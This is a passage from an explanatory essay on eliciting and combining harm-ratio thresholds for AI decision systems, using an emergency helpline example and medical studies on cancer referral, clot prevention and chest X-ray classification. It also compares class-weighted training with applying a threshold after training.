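People who cannot name a harm ratio may still know which of two systems they would prefer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) describes *metric elicitation*, a method that uses such choices to find a threshold by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

The helpline could begin with A and B. Suppose its developers can run the same model at two more cut-offs. System C finds 49 emergencies with 212 needless trips, and System D finds 45 with 70. One buyer might answer as follows:

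| Choice | Extra emergencies found by the first system | Extra needless trips | Trips per extra emergency | Buyer's answer | Threshold lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 8 | 132 | 16.5 | A | Below 5.7% |
| C or A? | 1 | 60 | 60 | A | Between 1.6% and 5.7% |
| A or D? | 3 | 82 | 27.3 | A | Between 1.6% and 3.5% |

After three questions, we know this buyer thinks a missed emergency is between 27 and 60 times worse than a needless trip. A buyer who had chosen B at the start would next have seen systems with fewer needless trips. Each comparison concerns the extra emergencies and extra trips, so the answers can't be mistaken for an average.

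The method works because the best cut-off for a calibrated model is the person's threshold. The person judges the system to be steadily worse as the cut-off moves away from that threshold in either direction, so each answer shows whether the best cut-off is higher or lower. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that the method tolerates some mistaken answers. They assume that the person assigns a fixed value to each correct decision, as in the ordinary net benefit formula.

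In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried metric elicitation on ten people, and they describe this as its first implementation. The volunteers imagined choosing a system for their own doctor to use in diagnosing cancer. The systems all used the same model, built from a public dataset on breast tumours, but with different cut-offs. For each pair, the volunteers saw flow charts and bar charts of what would happen to 100 patients, and clicked on the system they preferred. The program needed four comparisons to halve the range, and stopped when the range was narrower than five percentage points.

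| Threshold found | Harm ratio | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31 | 2 |
| 12.5% | 7 | 3 |
| 14.1% | 6 | 3 |
| 32.8% | 2 | 1 |
| 35.9% | 1.8 | 1 |

The program then showed each person 15 random pairs and checked whether the threshold it had found predicted their choices. The threshold predicted 91% of choices on average, ranging from 73% to 100% across people. Ali and colleagues note that they had no other method to compare this with. Some random pairs must have been easy, so a rather different threshold might have predicted many of the same choices.

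In interviews afterwards, all ten participants could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing systems was easier than putting a number on how much worse one error was. They also wanted a description of how each error would harm a patient, financially or emotionally. The study had not given them one, so they had to imagine the harms, and two people with the same values could have imagined different ones.

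The search was also too coarse for low thresholds. For the two people at 3.1%, the final range was 1.6% to 4.7%, so their harm ratios could be anywhere from 20 to 63. A program that halved the range of harm ratios rather than the range of thresholds, as the helpline example roughly does, would be much more precise for a rare and serious condition.

### Whether people act on their answers

Mittman and colleagues compared what the hospital doctors said with how doctors at the same hospitals had treated 47,889 patients. They estimated each patient's risk of a clot with a model and took the doctors' implied threshold to be the risk at which half of patients received heparin. They also used a published decision analysis, which adds up the consequences of treating and not treating, in money and in years of healthy life.

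| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors naming a probability | 5% | 19 |
| Doctors' count of 50 patients per clot (printed as 5.4%) | 4.3% | 22 |
| Doctors' prescribing | 1.25% | 79 |
| Decision analysis, at $100,000 per year of healthy life | 1.0% | 99 |
| Decision analysis, ignoring costs | 0.3% | 332 |

If the hospitals had followed the printed threshold of 5.4%, fewer than 4% of patients would have qualified for heparin. In fact 61% received it. If costs are ignored, the decision analysis supports treating everyone not at high risk of bleeding.

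The two stated thresholds have similar medians, but the 2024 version reports a correlation of −0.05 between the doctors' two answers, which is practically zero. The probability a doctor named did not help predict how many patients that doctor would treat to prevent a clot. At least one of the questions, and perhaps both, failed to measure a stable preference.

The 1.25% prescribing threshold is also doubtful. Only 26% of patients had a predicted risk above it, yet 61% received heparin. If the chance of receiving heparin rose with risk and passed one half at 1.25%, fewer than half of the other 74% would have received it, and the overall rate could hardly have been that high. If doctors had treated the 61% of patients at highest risk, the cut-off would have been below the median risk of roughly 0.7%. The gap between what doctors said and what they did is therefore probably wider than the paper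 reports. In the 2024 version, which used patients from a later period, the implied threshold was 0.55%. Many of those doctors were using a calculator that labelled patients as high-risk from 0.75%, so their prescribing partly reflected the calculator's threshold.

Mittman and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.9% and 1.5%, partly because several methods gave results in that range. One was the Youden index, which gave 0.9%. As with ovarian tumours, the threshold from this index mainly reflects how common the condition is, and about 1% of these patients had a clot. Its agreement with the decision analysis is a coincidence and is not evidence for either result.

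The gap may exist because the doctors have no clear idea what a 5% risk is. The 2024 version suggests that many of them sort patients into those with risk factors and those without, and never think about probabilities. In that case we can ignore the 5%. Alternatively, they may have a threshold of about 5% but believe that most of their patients are above it, when the average risk is about 1%. They would then be treating far more people than their own values justify, and a system that combined their stated threshold with accurate probabilities would correct the mistake. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because the doctors weren't asked to estimate any patient's risk.

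Kostopoulou and colleagues asked each GP to read nine descriptions of patients who might have bowel cancer, say how likely they were to refer each one, and judge the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. The GPs then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise both answers. They answered the questions about false alarms and about how bad each error was only after they had finished all nine patients.

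The number of false alarms a GP would accept did not predict how readily they referred patients, but the difference between their two severity ratings did, slightly. A GP whose ratings were 50 points further apart scored about 0.2 higher on a five-point scale of likelihood to refer. The strongest predictor was how much the GP thought referral benefits patients. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made GPs a little less inclined to refer, but there was no good evidence that it reduced the influence of their values.

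Kostopoulou and colleagues explain this with the theory that people, including doctors, make decisions by applying simple principles, such as "better safe than sorry", to the rough meaning of a risk. An exact count of false alarms does not fit that way of thinking. The counts clustered at round numbers and correlated only weakly (0.26) with the severity ratings, which supports this explanation.

However, this was not a fair test of the number of false alarms GPs said they would accept, because three of the patients had a risk of 1% to 2% and the other six had a risk of at least 5%. A GP who would accept 20 false alarms has a threshold of 4.8%, and one who would accept 48 has a threshold of 2.04%, so both should refer the same six patients. So should a GP who gave the median answer of 33. Including patients with risks of 2% to 5% would have shown much better whether GPs' answers match their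 referral decisions.

GPs do seem to have stable thresholds of some kind, even if a single numerical question often fails to elicit them. In earlier studies by the same group, 165 GPs judged patients with possible bowel cancer in one study and patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet in another, about a year apart. GPs who were more willing to refer in one study were also more willing in the other, but their ability to distinguish patients who needed referral from those who did not was uncorrelated between the studies.

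### A short protocol

The evidence supports the following procedure for an AI system, although nobody has tested the steps together:

1. Describe the action and what each error does to the person affected, including how often serious harm follows. Boone and colleagues found that such information changed people's answers, and the volunteers in the metric elicitation study asked for it.
2. Ask which error is worse, then offer choices between pairs of systems. State the extra cases found and the extra false alarms per 1,000 people. Choose the next pair by harm ratio, and include ratios low and high enough for everyone to refuse some trades and accept others.
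3. Ask for the threshold again in another form, about one person at the margin: "Would you send an ambulance to a caller with a 3% chance of an emergency?" Convert both answers to harm ratios and show the person any large discrepancy, so that they can reconsider.
4. Have the person decide on a dozen or so written cases with stated probabilities, most of them close to the threshold. If the decisions do not fit it, find out whether the person disbelieves the probabilities or rejects the trade-off.
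5. Record a range for each person, together with the exact wording of the questions and the number of people who refused to trade at all. The medians in the clot study agreed although the individual doctors' answers did not, and patients and professionals may need separate ranges, since Boone and colleagues found that patients accepted over three times as many false alarms per cancer.

Regret scales can help start the conversation, but a designer should not convert them directly into a threshold. The full procedure might take an hour per person. If it produces wide ranges, the designer can still use them as the limits of a decision curve. If one system is best across the whole range, the designer can choose it without a more exact answer.

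## When stakeholders want different thresholds

People who think carefully about both errors can still want different thresholds. Patients in England, for example, want tests for cancer at much lower risks than the national guideline requires. Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences for cancer investigation*, surveyed 3,469 people aged 40 or over at 26 general practices. Each person read up to three descriptions (6,930 in all) of symptoms that might indicate cancer of the bowel, lung or pancreas. Each description gave the risk of cancer (1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, chosen at random), the test, the likely treatment and the outlook. Participants then said whether they would have the test, and 88% said yes to their first description.

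The guideline, NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England. It uses a threshold of 3%, or a harm ratio of 32. A follow-up paper by Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016), *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, gives the share of people who wanted the test at each risk:

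| Stated risk | Bowel (colonoscopy) | Lung (chest X-ray) | Pancreas (ultrasound, then CT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 92% | 90% |
| 2% | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| 5% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 89% | 92% | 91% |

The risk made a clear difference only for bowel cancer, which has the most invasive test. If we read the bowel answers as thresholds, about 81% of people have a threshold of 1% or less, 11% have one above 10%, and 8% are in between, so few patients' own thresholds are near 3%. For all three cancers, people in their sixties were more likely to want a test than those aged 40 to 59, and people aged 70 or over were less likely.

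The answers about pancreatic cancer are hard to reconcile with the threshold formula. Participants read that early detection does not necessarily improve survival. This reduces the benefit of testing and should raise the threshold, but about nine in ten still wanted the test at every level of risk. Perhaps they wanted to know either way. One woman interviewed for an Australian study, *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, would want a test at 1% or at 5% because "my fear of getting cancer outweighs the percentage". If reassurance is worth more to her than the trouble of the test, a needless test does her no net harm, and her threshold is zero.

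### What happens when tests have a cost

The English survey made it easy to say yes to a test. It told people that their symptoms might mean cancer, offered one test or nothing, and did not ask them to pay or wait. Hollinghurst and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking those who wanted a test how much they would pay for it. They hoped the amounts would fall at low risks, revealing a threshold, but the average for a colonoscopy was £380 at a risk of 1% and £367 at 10%. Only the chest X-ray showed a clear rise, from £305 to £365. About a fifth of participants would pay nothing, half of them because they did not believe they should pay for healthcare. When 48 people repeated the survey two weeks later, 47 gave the same yes-or-no answer, but only 14 of the 42 who named an amount both times named the same one.

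Venning, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, ran a choice experiment with 3,013 Australians aged 40 or over. The symptoms carried a cancer risk of roughly 0.6% to 3.3%, but participants did not see this figure. They could choose one of two tests, or watch the symptoms and see the doctor again in two to four weeks. The tests differed in type, cost, waiting time, travel time and whether the patient knew the doctor. Cost and waiting time affected participants' choices most.

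Participants were more willing to decline testing when the risk was below 1%. Venning and colleagues write that most people declined at about this level, but their coefficients imply that only roughly 35% to 45% would decline at the lowest risk if both tests were average in every respect, compared with 7% to 13% at the higher risks. If both tests were free, the same coefficients imply that under 10% would decline even at the lowest risk, which is close to the English result. Much of the English enthusiasm for testing therefore probably depends on people not having to pay for it themselves.

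### Facts, values and who bears the harm

Two people can want different thresholds without having different values. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly short 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone. His hormone level is low by American standards but normal by those of many other countries, so experts disagree about whether he has a deficiency. His doctor may think that a small or non-existent gain in height does not justify two years of daily injections with rare side effects. The boy may think that even a chance of two extra centimetres does. The insurer and the drug company, which will not have the injections, may want something else.

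The threshold depends on how well the action works, so stakeholders may want different thresholds because they disagree about how much early treatment helps. This can look like a disagreement about values, but better evidence about the treatment could settle it. Such disagreements may be common, since the English GPs' belief in the benefits of referral was the strongest predictor of whether they referred.

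Stakeholders may also want different thresholds because they count harm to different people. Suppose a needless colonoscopy does a patient one unit of harm and a needed one does her 99 units of good, so her own threshold is 1%. If every colonoscopy also does two units of harm to other patients by making them wait longer, counting that harm raises the threshold to 3%, just as counting displaced callers raised the helpline's threshold. The patient and a guideline committee could agree on all these values and still want different thresholds, because she is deciding for herself while the committee is deciding for everyone.

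When stakeholders disagree, an organisation should therefore first give them all the same facts and the same list of who is harmed, then ask them again. It can respond to any remaining disagreement in four ways.

### Checking whether the disagreement matters

Suppose a patients' group wants a helpline to use a threshold of 1%, the helpline's doctors want 5%, and the ambulance service wants 20%. System A has the higher net benefit at 1% and 5%, and System B has the higher net benefit at 20%. If the ambulance service had wanted 5.5%, System A would have been best for all three groups, and the helpline could have bought it without getting them to agree on a threshold. A decision curve over the full range of thresholds shows whether one system is best for every group.

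Comparing net benefit across a range of thresholds works better for choosing a model than for choosing a cut-off. One model may be the best available at every threshold from 1% to 20%, but the helpline still has to decide whether to send an ambulance to a caller with a 10% risk. The patients and doctors would want one sent, but the ambulance service would not.

Even then, the disagreement may matter little. For example, one group of women with possible ovarian cancer might prefer a threshold of 6% and another a threshold of 10%. If a hospital used the ADNEX model with one of these thresholds for everyone, the group that preferred the other would lose less than the equivalent of two cancers found per 1,000 women. The hospital should calculate this loss before holding a long consultation.

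### Letting each person choose

Yu and colleagues point out that applying a group's values to an individual raises the issue of autonomy. One way to avoid this is to let each person set their own threshold. A system that calculates a probability can do this easily by comparing the probability with that person's threshold. Individual thresholds suit decisions that mainly affect one person and give that person time to think.

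The main objection to letting people set their own thresholds is that one person's threshold can harm someone else. A caller who wants an ambulance at a 0.1% risk may delay one for a caller with a heart attack. This objection applies only to people who want a lower threshold than the service would choose, since a higher one frees up capacity without harming other patients. In the English survey, 11% of people declined a colonoscopy even at a 10% risk, and nobody else would have gained from giving them one. A reasonable compromise is a common default that people can raise freely but can lower only when there is spare capacity.

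It is less clear how to let people set their own threshold when the system is a language model. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), a small pilot study, tested four models on two patients' cases, adding statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's preferences every time but changed their ratings by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. (The paper's text also gives 3% to 7%, which does not match its own numbers.) DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the expected direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time. Instructing one of the models, GPT-5.2, to list the patient's values first did not help.

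Nobody knows how much the models should have changed their advice, since a good doctor might recommend the same treatment to patients with different values if the evidence for it were strong. Basu also ran each case only once and relied on the models' own ratings. Still, a model's statement that it has considered a patient's values is poor evidence that those values affected its advice.

Showing a model examples may not work reliably either. According to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the researcher Isaac Kohane gave two models sample clinical decisions as guidance. GPT-4's decisions became more like Kohane's own, and Claude's became less like them.

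### Letting an accountable body choose

When people compete for the same ambulances or scanners, someone has to set a common threshold, and it should be someone the public can question, such as NICE. Few of the recommendations in NICE's previous cancer guideline had applied to risks below 5%. Its committee wanted a lower threshold to improve diagnosis, and NICE explains that the committee agreed on 3% after considering the financial cost and clinical downsides of recommending more referrals. The committee probably knew what patients wanted, since its clinical lead, according to the GP magazine Pulse, was Willie Hamilton, who had co-written the English survey.

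The weakness of this approach is that an accountable body can still fail to give a good reason for its threshold. In its *Stakeholder consultation comments table*, NICE describes its method as consensus-based and pragmatic, and says stakeholders found it broadly reasonable. An article in Pulse, *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, complained that the panel had not made a cogent case for a 3% threshold based on simple combinations of symptoms. If the panel had also published the harm ratio, critics could have asked whether a missed cancer is as bad as 32 needless referrals, and whose harm the panel had counted.

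Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for common standards in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that all its stakeholders have negotiated, instead of trying to satisfy people's combined preferences. A helpline could then ask what a triage service owes its callers, which may be easier to agree on than how much each group minds false alarms and missed cases. The negotiation would still have to produce a numerical threshold, though, and groups with more time and money might dominate it.

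If no public body sets a language model's trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, the developer does, often without choosing a number. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors provided the human feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Patients had no say in choosing the contractors.

A widely used model can also make medical advice more uniform than doctors' own judgement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 American doctors and 12 models 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The researchers put each dilemma to each model ten times. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors.

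Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among the individual doctors. The other four gave patients' autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. These percentages are rough, since the top priority changed for half the models when other doctors reassessed which values each option served. The dilemmas did not test thresholds directly, but the models' consistency matters for thresholds too, because a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor, while asking the same model again will usually produce the same advice.

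Goldberg and colleagues have proposed that clinical AI systems carry a "Values In the Model" label. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* explains that the label would show how a system decides cases in which values conflict, and whether its decisions tend to match those of most patients, clinicians or insurers. A label could also state the system's harm ratio for each decision. That would help a hospital choose between systems, but the hospital would still have to decide which group's values to follow.

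A hospital could instead run each case through several models with different priorities and combine their outputs by vote. Chandak and colleagues point out that someone would have to choose the models and decide how much each vote counts, and those are value judgements too.

### Combining the thresholds

The helpline could also average the thresholds its three groups want, which sounds neutral. However, the answer depends on the scale it uses:

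| What the helpline averages | Average | Resulting threshold | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (1%, 5%, 20%) | 8.7% | 8.7% | B |
| Odds (1/99, 1/19, 1/4) | 0.104 | 9.4% | B |
| Log odds (−4.60, −2.94, −1.39) | −2.98 | 4.9% | A |
| Harm ratios (99, 19, 4) | 40.7 | 2.4% | A |

All four rows describe the same three opinions. The helpline would buy System B if it averaged the probabilities or the odds, and System A if it averaged the log odds or the harm ratios.

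To see why, suppose the helpline adds up the benefits and harms for all three groups. It should then send an ambulance when

p × (sum of the Bs) > (1 − p) × (sum of the Hs)

so the joint threshold is the sum of the Hs divided by the sum of the Hs and Bs together. Each group's threshold gives only the ratio between its own B and H, so the helpline has to make an assumption about their size. It could make any of these three:

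- **Finding an emergency is worth the same to every group.** If each B is 1, the Hs are 1/99, 1/19 and 1/4, and the joint threshold is 9.4%, the same as from averaging the odds.
- **A needless trip is equally bad for every group.** If each H is 1, the Bs are 99, 19 and 4. The joint threshold is 3/(3 + 122), or 2.4%, the same as from averaging the harm ratios.
- **B and H add up to the same total for every group.** If the total is 1, the Hs are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and the joint threshold is 8.7%, the same as from averaging the probabilities.

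Averaging the log odds does not match any of these assumptions, but it gives the same answer whether the helpline starts from the harm ratios or from their inverses.

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Doubling all of one group's values leaves its own threshold unchanged but doubles its influence on the sum, and the threshold doesn't show whether the doubling is justified. Using money as a common unit does not solve it. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review, describes a study in which health professionals would pay €138 for a one-point rise in a test's detection rate and €267 for a one-point fall in its false positive rate. Women would pay €53 and €112 for the same changes. Both groups valued the second improvement about twice as much as the first, so they nearly agreed on the trade-off. But adding up the euros would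 give each professional about two and a half times the weight of each woman, perhaps only because professionals earn more or were not thinking of their own money.

Yu and colleagues warn that the utilities of competing parties are fundamentally incompatible. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result. Choosing a single threshold largely avoids this problem. If each group likes a threshold less the further it is from the group's own, in either direction, the median threshold would beat any alternative in a majority vote. The median of the helpline's three thresholds is 5%, whichever scale the helpline uses.

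The median is also harder to manipulate. Tan and colleagues object that combining preferences can reward people for misreporting them. If the ambulance service exaggerated by asking for 50% instead of 20%, the average of the probabilities would rise from 8.7% to 18.7%, but the median would stay at 5%.

However, the median ignores how much each group stands to lose. If two groups find needless trips slightly annoying and the third is made up of people who may die at home, the third can be outvoted every time. The result also depends on who gets a vote. If a second ambulance service joined and wanted 20%, anything between 5% and 20% would be a median. When several thresholds have to be settled together, such as one for the clinic and one for the ambulance, there may be no combination that beats all the others in a vote. If the helpline combines thresholds, the median is a better starting point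 than any average, but the helpline should also publish each group's threshold so that the outvoted groups can see how far the result is from what they wanted.

### Why averaging a decision curve misleads

It may seem better to leave the thresholds alone and average the net benefit of each system over everyone's thresholds. This amounts to taking the area under the decision curve, weighted by how many people have each threshold. As the comparison with the Brier curve showed, net benefit gives a true positive the same value at every threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that one could instead assume that a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, and measure the benefit in false alarms. For 1,000 callers to the helpline, the two versions give:

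| Group's threshold | A, in emergencies found | B, in emergencies found | A, in needless trips avoided | B, in needless trips avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.5 | 39.8 | 4,600 | 3,940 |
| 5% | 40.0 | 38.9 | 760 | 740 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 35.0 | 40 | 140 |
| Average | 32.2 | 37.9 | 1,800 | 1,607 |

In every row except the last, the same system comes out ahead in both units. The averages disagree because the unit determines whose preference counts most. When net benefit is measured in emergencies, the ambulance service's preference for B is worth 25, which outweighs the other two groups' preference for A. When it is measured in needless trips, the patients' preference for A is worth 660, which outweighs the ambulance service's preference for B.

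In a more extreme example from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, half of a population has a threshold of 10% for a decision that hardly matters to them, and the other half has a threshold of 11% for a decision that is a matter of life and death. An average that weights both halves equally is useless because almost all the benefit and harm falls on the second half.

The right unit for net benefit depends on why people's thresholds differ. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared their two heart disease models for prescribing statins. They assumed that thresholds varied around 10% mainly because statins work better for some people than for others. On that assumption, the benefit of treatment varies and the harm stays the same, so they measured net benefit in false alarms before averaging. If thresholds had varied because some patients mind side effects more, the usual unit, detected cases, would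 have been right.

All these averages also assume that the model works equally well for people with high and low thresholds, which is often doubtful. Older patients, for example, may have both higher thresholds for surgery and less predictable illnesses.

In the statin example, the fuller model was better by 0.7 true positives per 100 people, whether the researchers averaged across thresholds or gave everyone a threshold of 10%. The thresholds were close together and the same model was better at all of them, so any reasonable average would have favoured it. An average is most likely to mislead when different systems are best at different thresholds within the range, and then an organisation may not need to choose just one. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues advise against choosing one model for everybody if different models are better for different groups and clinicians can tell which group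 a patient belongs to.

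## Building the trade-off into an AI system

Suppose the helpline chooses the median threshold of 5%, which corresponds to a harm ratio of 19. Its developers can count each missed emergency 19 times as heavily as a false alarm when they train the model. They can instead train the model without a harm ratio and add a rule that sends an ambulance when the predicted probability of an emergency is at least 5%. If the system is a language model, they can also write the trade-off into its instructions.

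All three approaches would produce the same decisions if the model learned everything it could from its data and followed instructions exactly, but real models do neither. Applying a rule to the model's probabilities is usually the best choice, because outsiders can read the rule and developers can change it without retraining the model.

### Weighting the training loss

A *loss function* measures how bad a prediction was, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Under log loss, a model that reports a probability p loses −log p if the caller has an emergency and −log(1 − p) if not. *Class-weighted* loss multiplies each of these by a weight, w₁ for emergencies and w₀ for other callers. For a caller whose true probability is q, the expected loss is then

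−w₁ × q × log p − w₀ × (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

Without weights, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best report is q itself. With weights, the best report is

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

The weights multiply the odds of an emergency by w₁/w₀. A caller with a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19, so a ratio of 19 makes the odds even.

| True probability | Best report, harm ratio 19 | Best report, harm ratio 99 |
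|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

A cut-off of 50% on the weighted reports gives the same decisions as a cut-off of 5% on the true probabilities. This is convenient because many classifiers use 50% by default, but the reports are no longer calibrated and people can easily misuse them. If a second team applied the 5% threshold to a model that the first team had already weighted, the system would count the harm ratio twice. It would send an ambulance to anyone with a true risk above 0.28%, which corresponds to a harm ratio of 361. If the second team instead noticed the poor calibration, corrected it and kept the 50% cut-off, the harm ratio would drop to one.

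Developers also weight classes because one class is rare, which has nothing to do with harm. They often weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. With a 50% cut-off, this sets the threshold equal to the prevalence, as the Youden index does. For the helpline, where 5% of callers have an emergency, this happens to match the chosen threshold. If only 1% of callers had an emergency, the same procedure would give a harm ratio of 99.

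### Weighted training compared with a later adjustment

Weighting the loss seems sensible because it should make the model learn what matters most for the decision. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs that researchers often use to compare image classifiers. Each of the 91,324 X-rays was labelled with one condition or with "no finding". The researchers picked one condition at a time and gave it 99 times the weight of every other class.

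They trained a standard neural network five times with the weights and five times without. They then converted the probabilities from the networks trained without the weights into weighted reports, using the formula above extended to many classes, so that they could judge both methods by the same weighted loss. They also calculated a utility, in which each correct classification scores the weight of its class and each wrong one scores zero. The figures are averages over the five runs. Lower loss and higher utility are better.

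| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
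| Cats (10 classes of photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment gave a lower loss in every row, even though the weighted networks were trained to minimize that loss. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted runs.

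The differences in utility are smaller, and for two of the conditions the utilities were equal to three decimal places. Autor and colleagues expected this, because a change in a probability often leaves the classification unchanged. A hospital that acts on the classification should care more about the utility. The pneumonia result is also less certain than it looks, because pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the images. That would be about 55 images in the test set, so a few X-rays could noticeably change the utility.

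The harm ratio still has to enter somewhere. Weighted training did much better on the weighted loss than unweighted probabilities that nobody had adjusted.

For a yes-or-no decision like the helpline's, the choice between weighting and later adjustment may hardly matter. Three of the same researchers had earlier trained networks to detect only pneumonia, and found effects in the same direction that were too small to matter much in practice. Autor and colleagues suggest that weighting does more damage when the model has more classes to tell apart. They also cite Vanderschueren and colleagues, who compared approaches and concluded that including the costs in the decision matters more than whether that happens during training or afterwards.

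### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating two tasks. *Learning* means working out from an image how probable each condition is. *Choosing* means deciding what to report, given those probabilities. Weights lead to the right choice, but they can reduce how much the model gains from learning.

The table of best reports shows why. With a harm ratio of 99, the best report is 96% for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. A network that confused these two patients would add very little to its loss, so training does little to make it tell them apart. In the extreme case where only pneumonia cases carry any weight, the best report is 100% for every patient, and the network has nothing to learn. Without weights, the best reports are 20% and 50%, and confusing the patients adds much more to the loss.

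This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Someone with a harm ratio of 99 would treat both patients, so failing to distinguish them does no harm in itself. The network needs to distinguish patients just above a 1% risk from those just below it. Perhaps learning to separate the clear cases gives it features that also help with the borderline ones. This would fit the finding that weighting worsened the loss more than the utility, but the experiments do not test it.

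### When separation is best

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans tries to show when developers should keep preferences out of training altogether. He treats training as a choice of how far to spread the model's probabilities. The spread ranges from none, when the model has learned nothing and gives every caller the average risk of 5%, to the maximum, when it has learned everything and correctly gives each caller either 0% or 100%. Spreading the probabilities further takes more data, a larger model or longer training, and the loss function determines how much spread is worth those resources.

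If weighting the loss lowers the reward for spread at every probability, the weighted model will produce probabilities closer to the average. Anyone who maximises expected utility does at least as well with the unweighted model's more spread-out probabilities, whatever their harm ratio, because they can ignore distinctions they don't need. It is therefore best to train the model without the harm ratio and apply it afterwards. Gans calls this the separation principle.

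A hypothetical example shows how weighting can permanently lose information. Suppose an unweighted model gives calibrated probabilities of 1% for half of the 1,000 helpline callers and 9% for the other half. With a harm ratio of 16.5 and a threshold of 5.7%, the helpline sends an ambulance to each of the 500 callers at 9%. It makes 455 needless trips and misses five emergencies, a total harm equivalent to 537.5 needless trips. Now suppose a weighted model learns less, and its probabilities are 4.5% and 5.5% after correction for the weights. Neither reaches the threshold, so the helpline sends no ambulances and misses all 50 emergencies, a harm equivalent to 825 needless trips. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the model gives the two groups nearly the same probability.

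### The condition that can fail

The argument assumes that weighting makes spread less valuable, but Gans shows that it need not. For class-weighted log loss, the assumption holds only if neither weight is greater than one. The size of the weights matters, even though only their ratio affects the best report, because it determines how much the data count relative to the costs of learning, such as the penalties developers add to stop a model from becoming too complex.

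Gans gives a formula for how much a weighted loss rewards the model for telling apart cases near a probability q, relative to the unweighted loss:

relative reward = w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + qw₁)

Here it is for three pairs of weights that all express a harm ratio of 19:

| Weights (emergency, other) | Near 1% | Near 5% | Near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1/19 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
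| 19 and 1 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 1.90 |

Only the weights in the top row meet the condition. With weights of 19 and 1, the weighted loss gives a larger reward for learning than the unweighted loss does at every probability, so weighted training could produce the better model. With weights of 1.9 and 0.1, whose average is one, the reward is larger below the 5% threshold and smaller above it.

Gans presents the theorem as an explanation of what Autor and colleagues found, but it does not strictly cover their experiments. The theorem deals with two outcomes, while their experiments used ten or more classes. In the CIFAR experiments the weights averaged one, so the weight on the emphasised class was well above one. The theorem also assumes that trained models can be ranked from less to more informative, but one model may be better at recognising strokes and another at recognising heart attacks.

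Developers can check whether Gans's explanation applies to their own system by training one model with weights and one without, calibrating both, and comparing how widely their probabilities spread. If the unweighted model's probabilities are not consistently more spread out, the explanation does not apply. A more direct test is to compare the two models' net benefit at the chosen threshold.

The practical case for separation is stronger than the theorem, because organisations often change their threshold. A helpline that keeps the harm ratio in a rule can raise its threshold when ambulances run short, or set different thresholds for different callers, whereas one that built the ratio into training would have to retrain the model or work backwards from its weighted reports. Training for one threshold can still work well, as it did for the breast cancer model that Flores and colleagues tested,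 but only while the threshold stays near the one the developers intended.

Weighted training can also produce a different threshold from the one intended. Gans points out that the usual penalties on model complexity do not grow in proportion to the class weights. These penalties pull the model's predictions towards the middle, so a developer who sets a weight of 19 and uses a 50% cut-off may get a system with a harm ratio other than 19 to 1. Applying the intended threshold to calibrated probabilities avoids this problem.

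### When users cannot apply the rule

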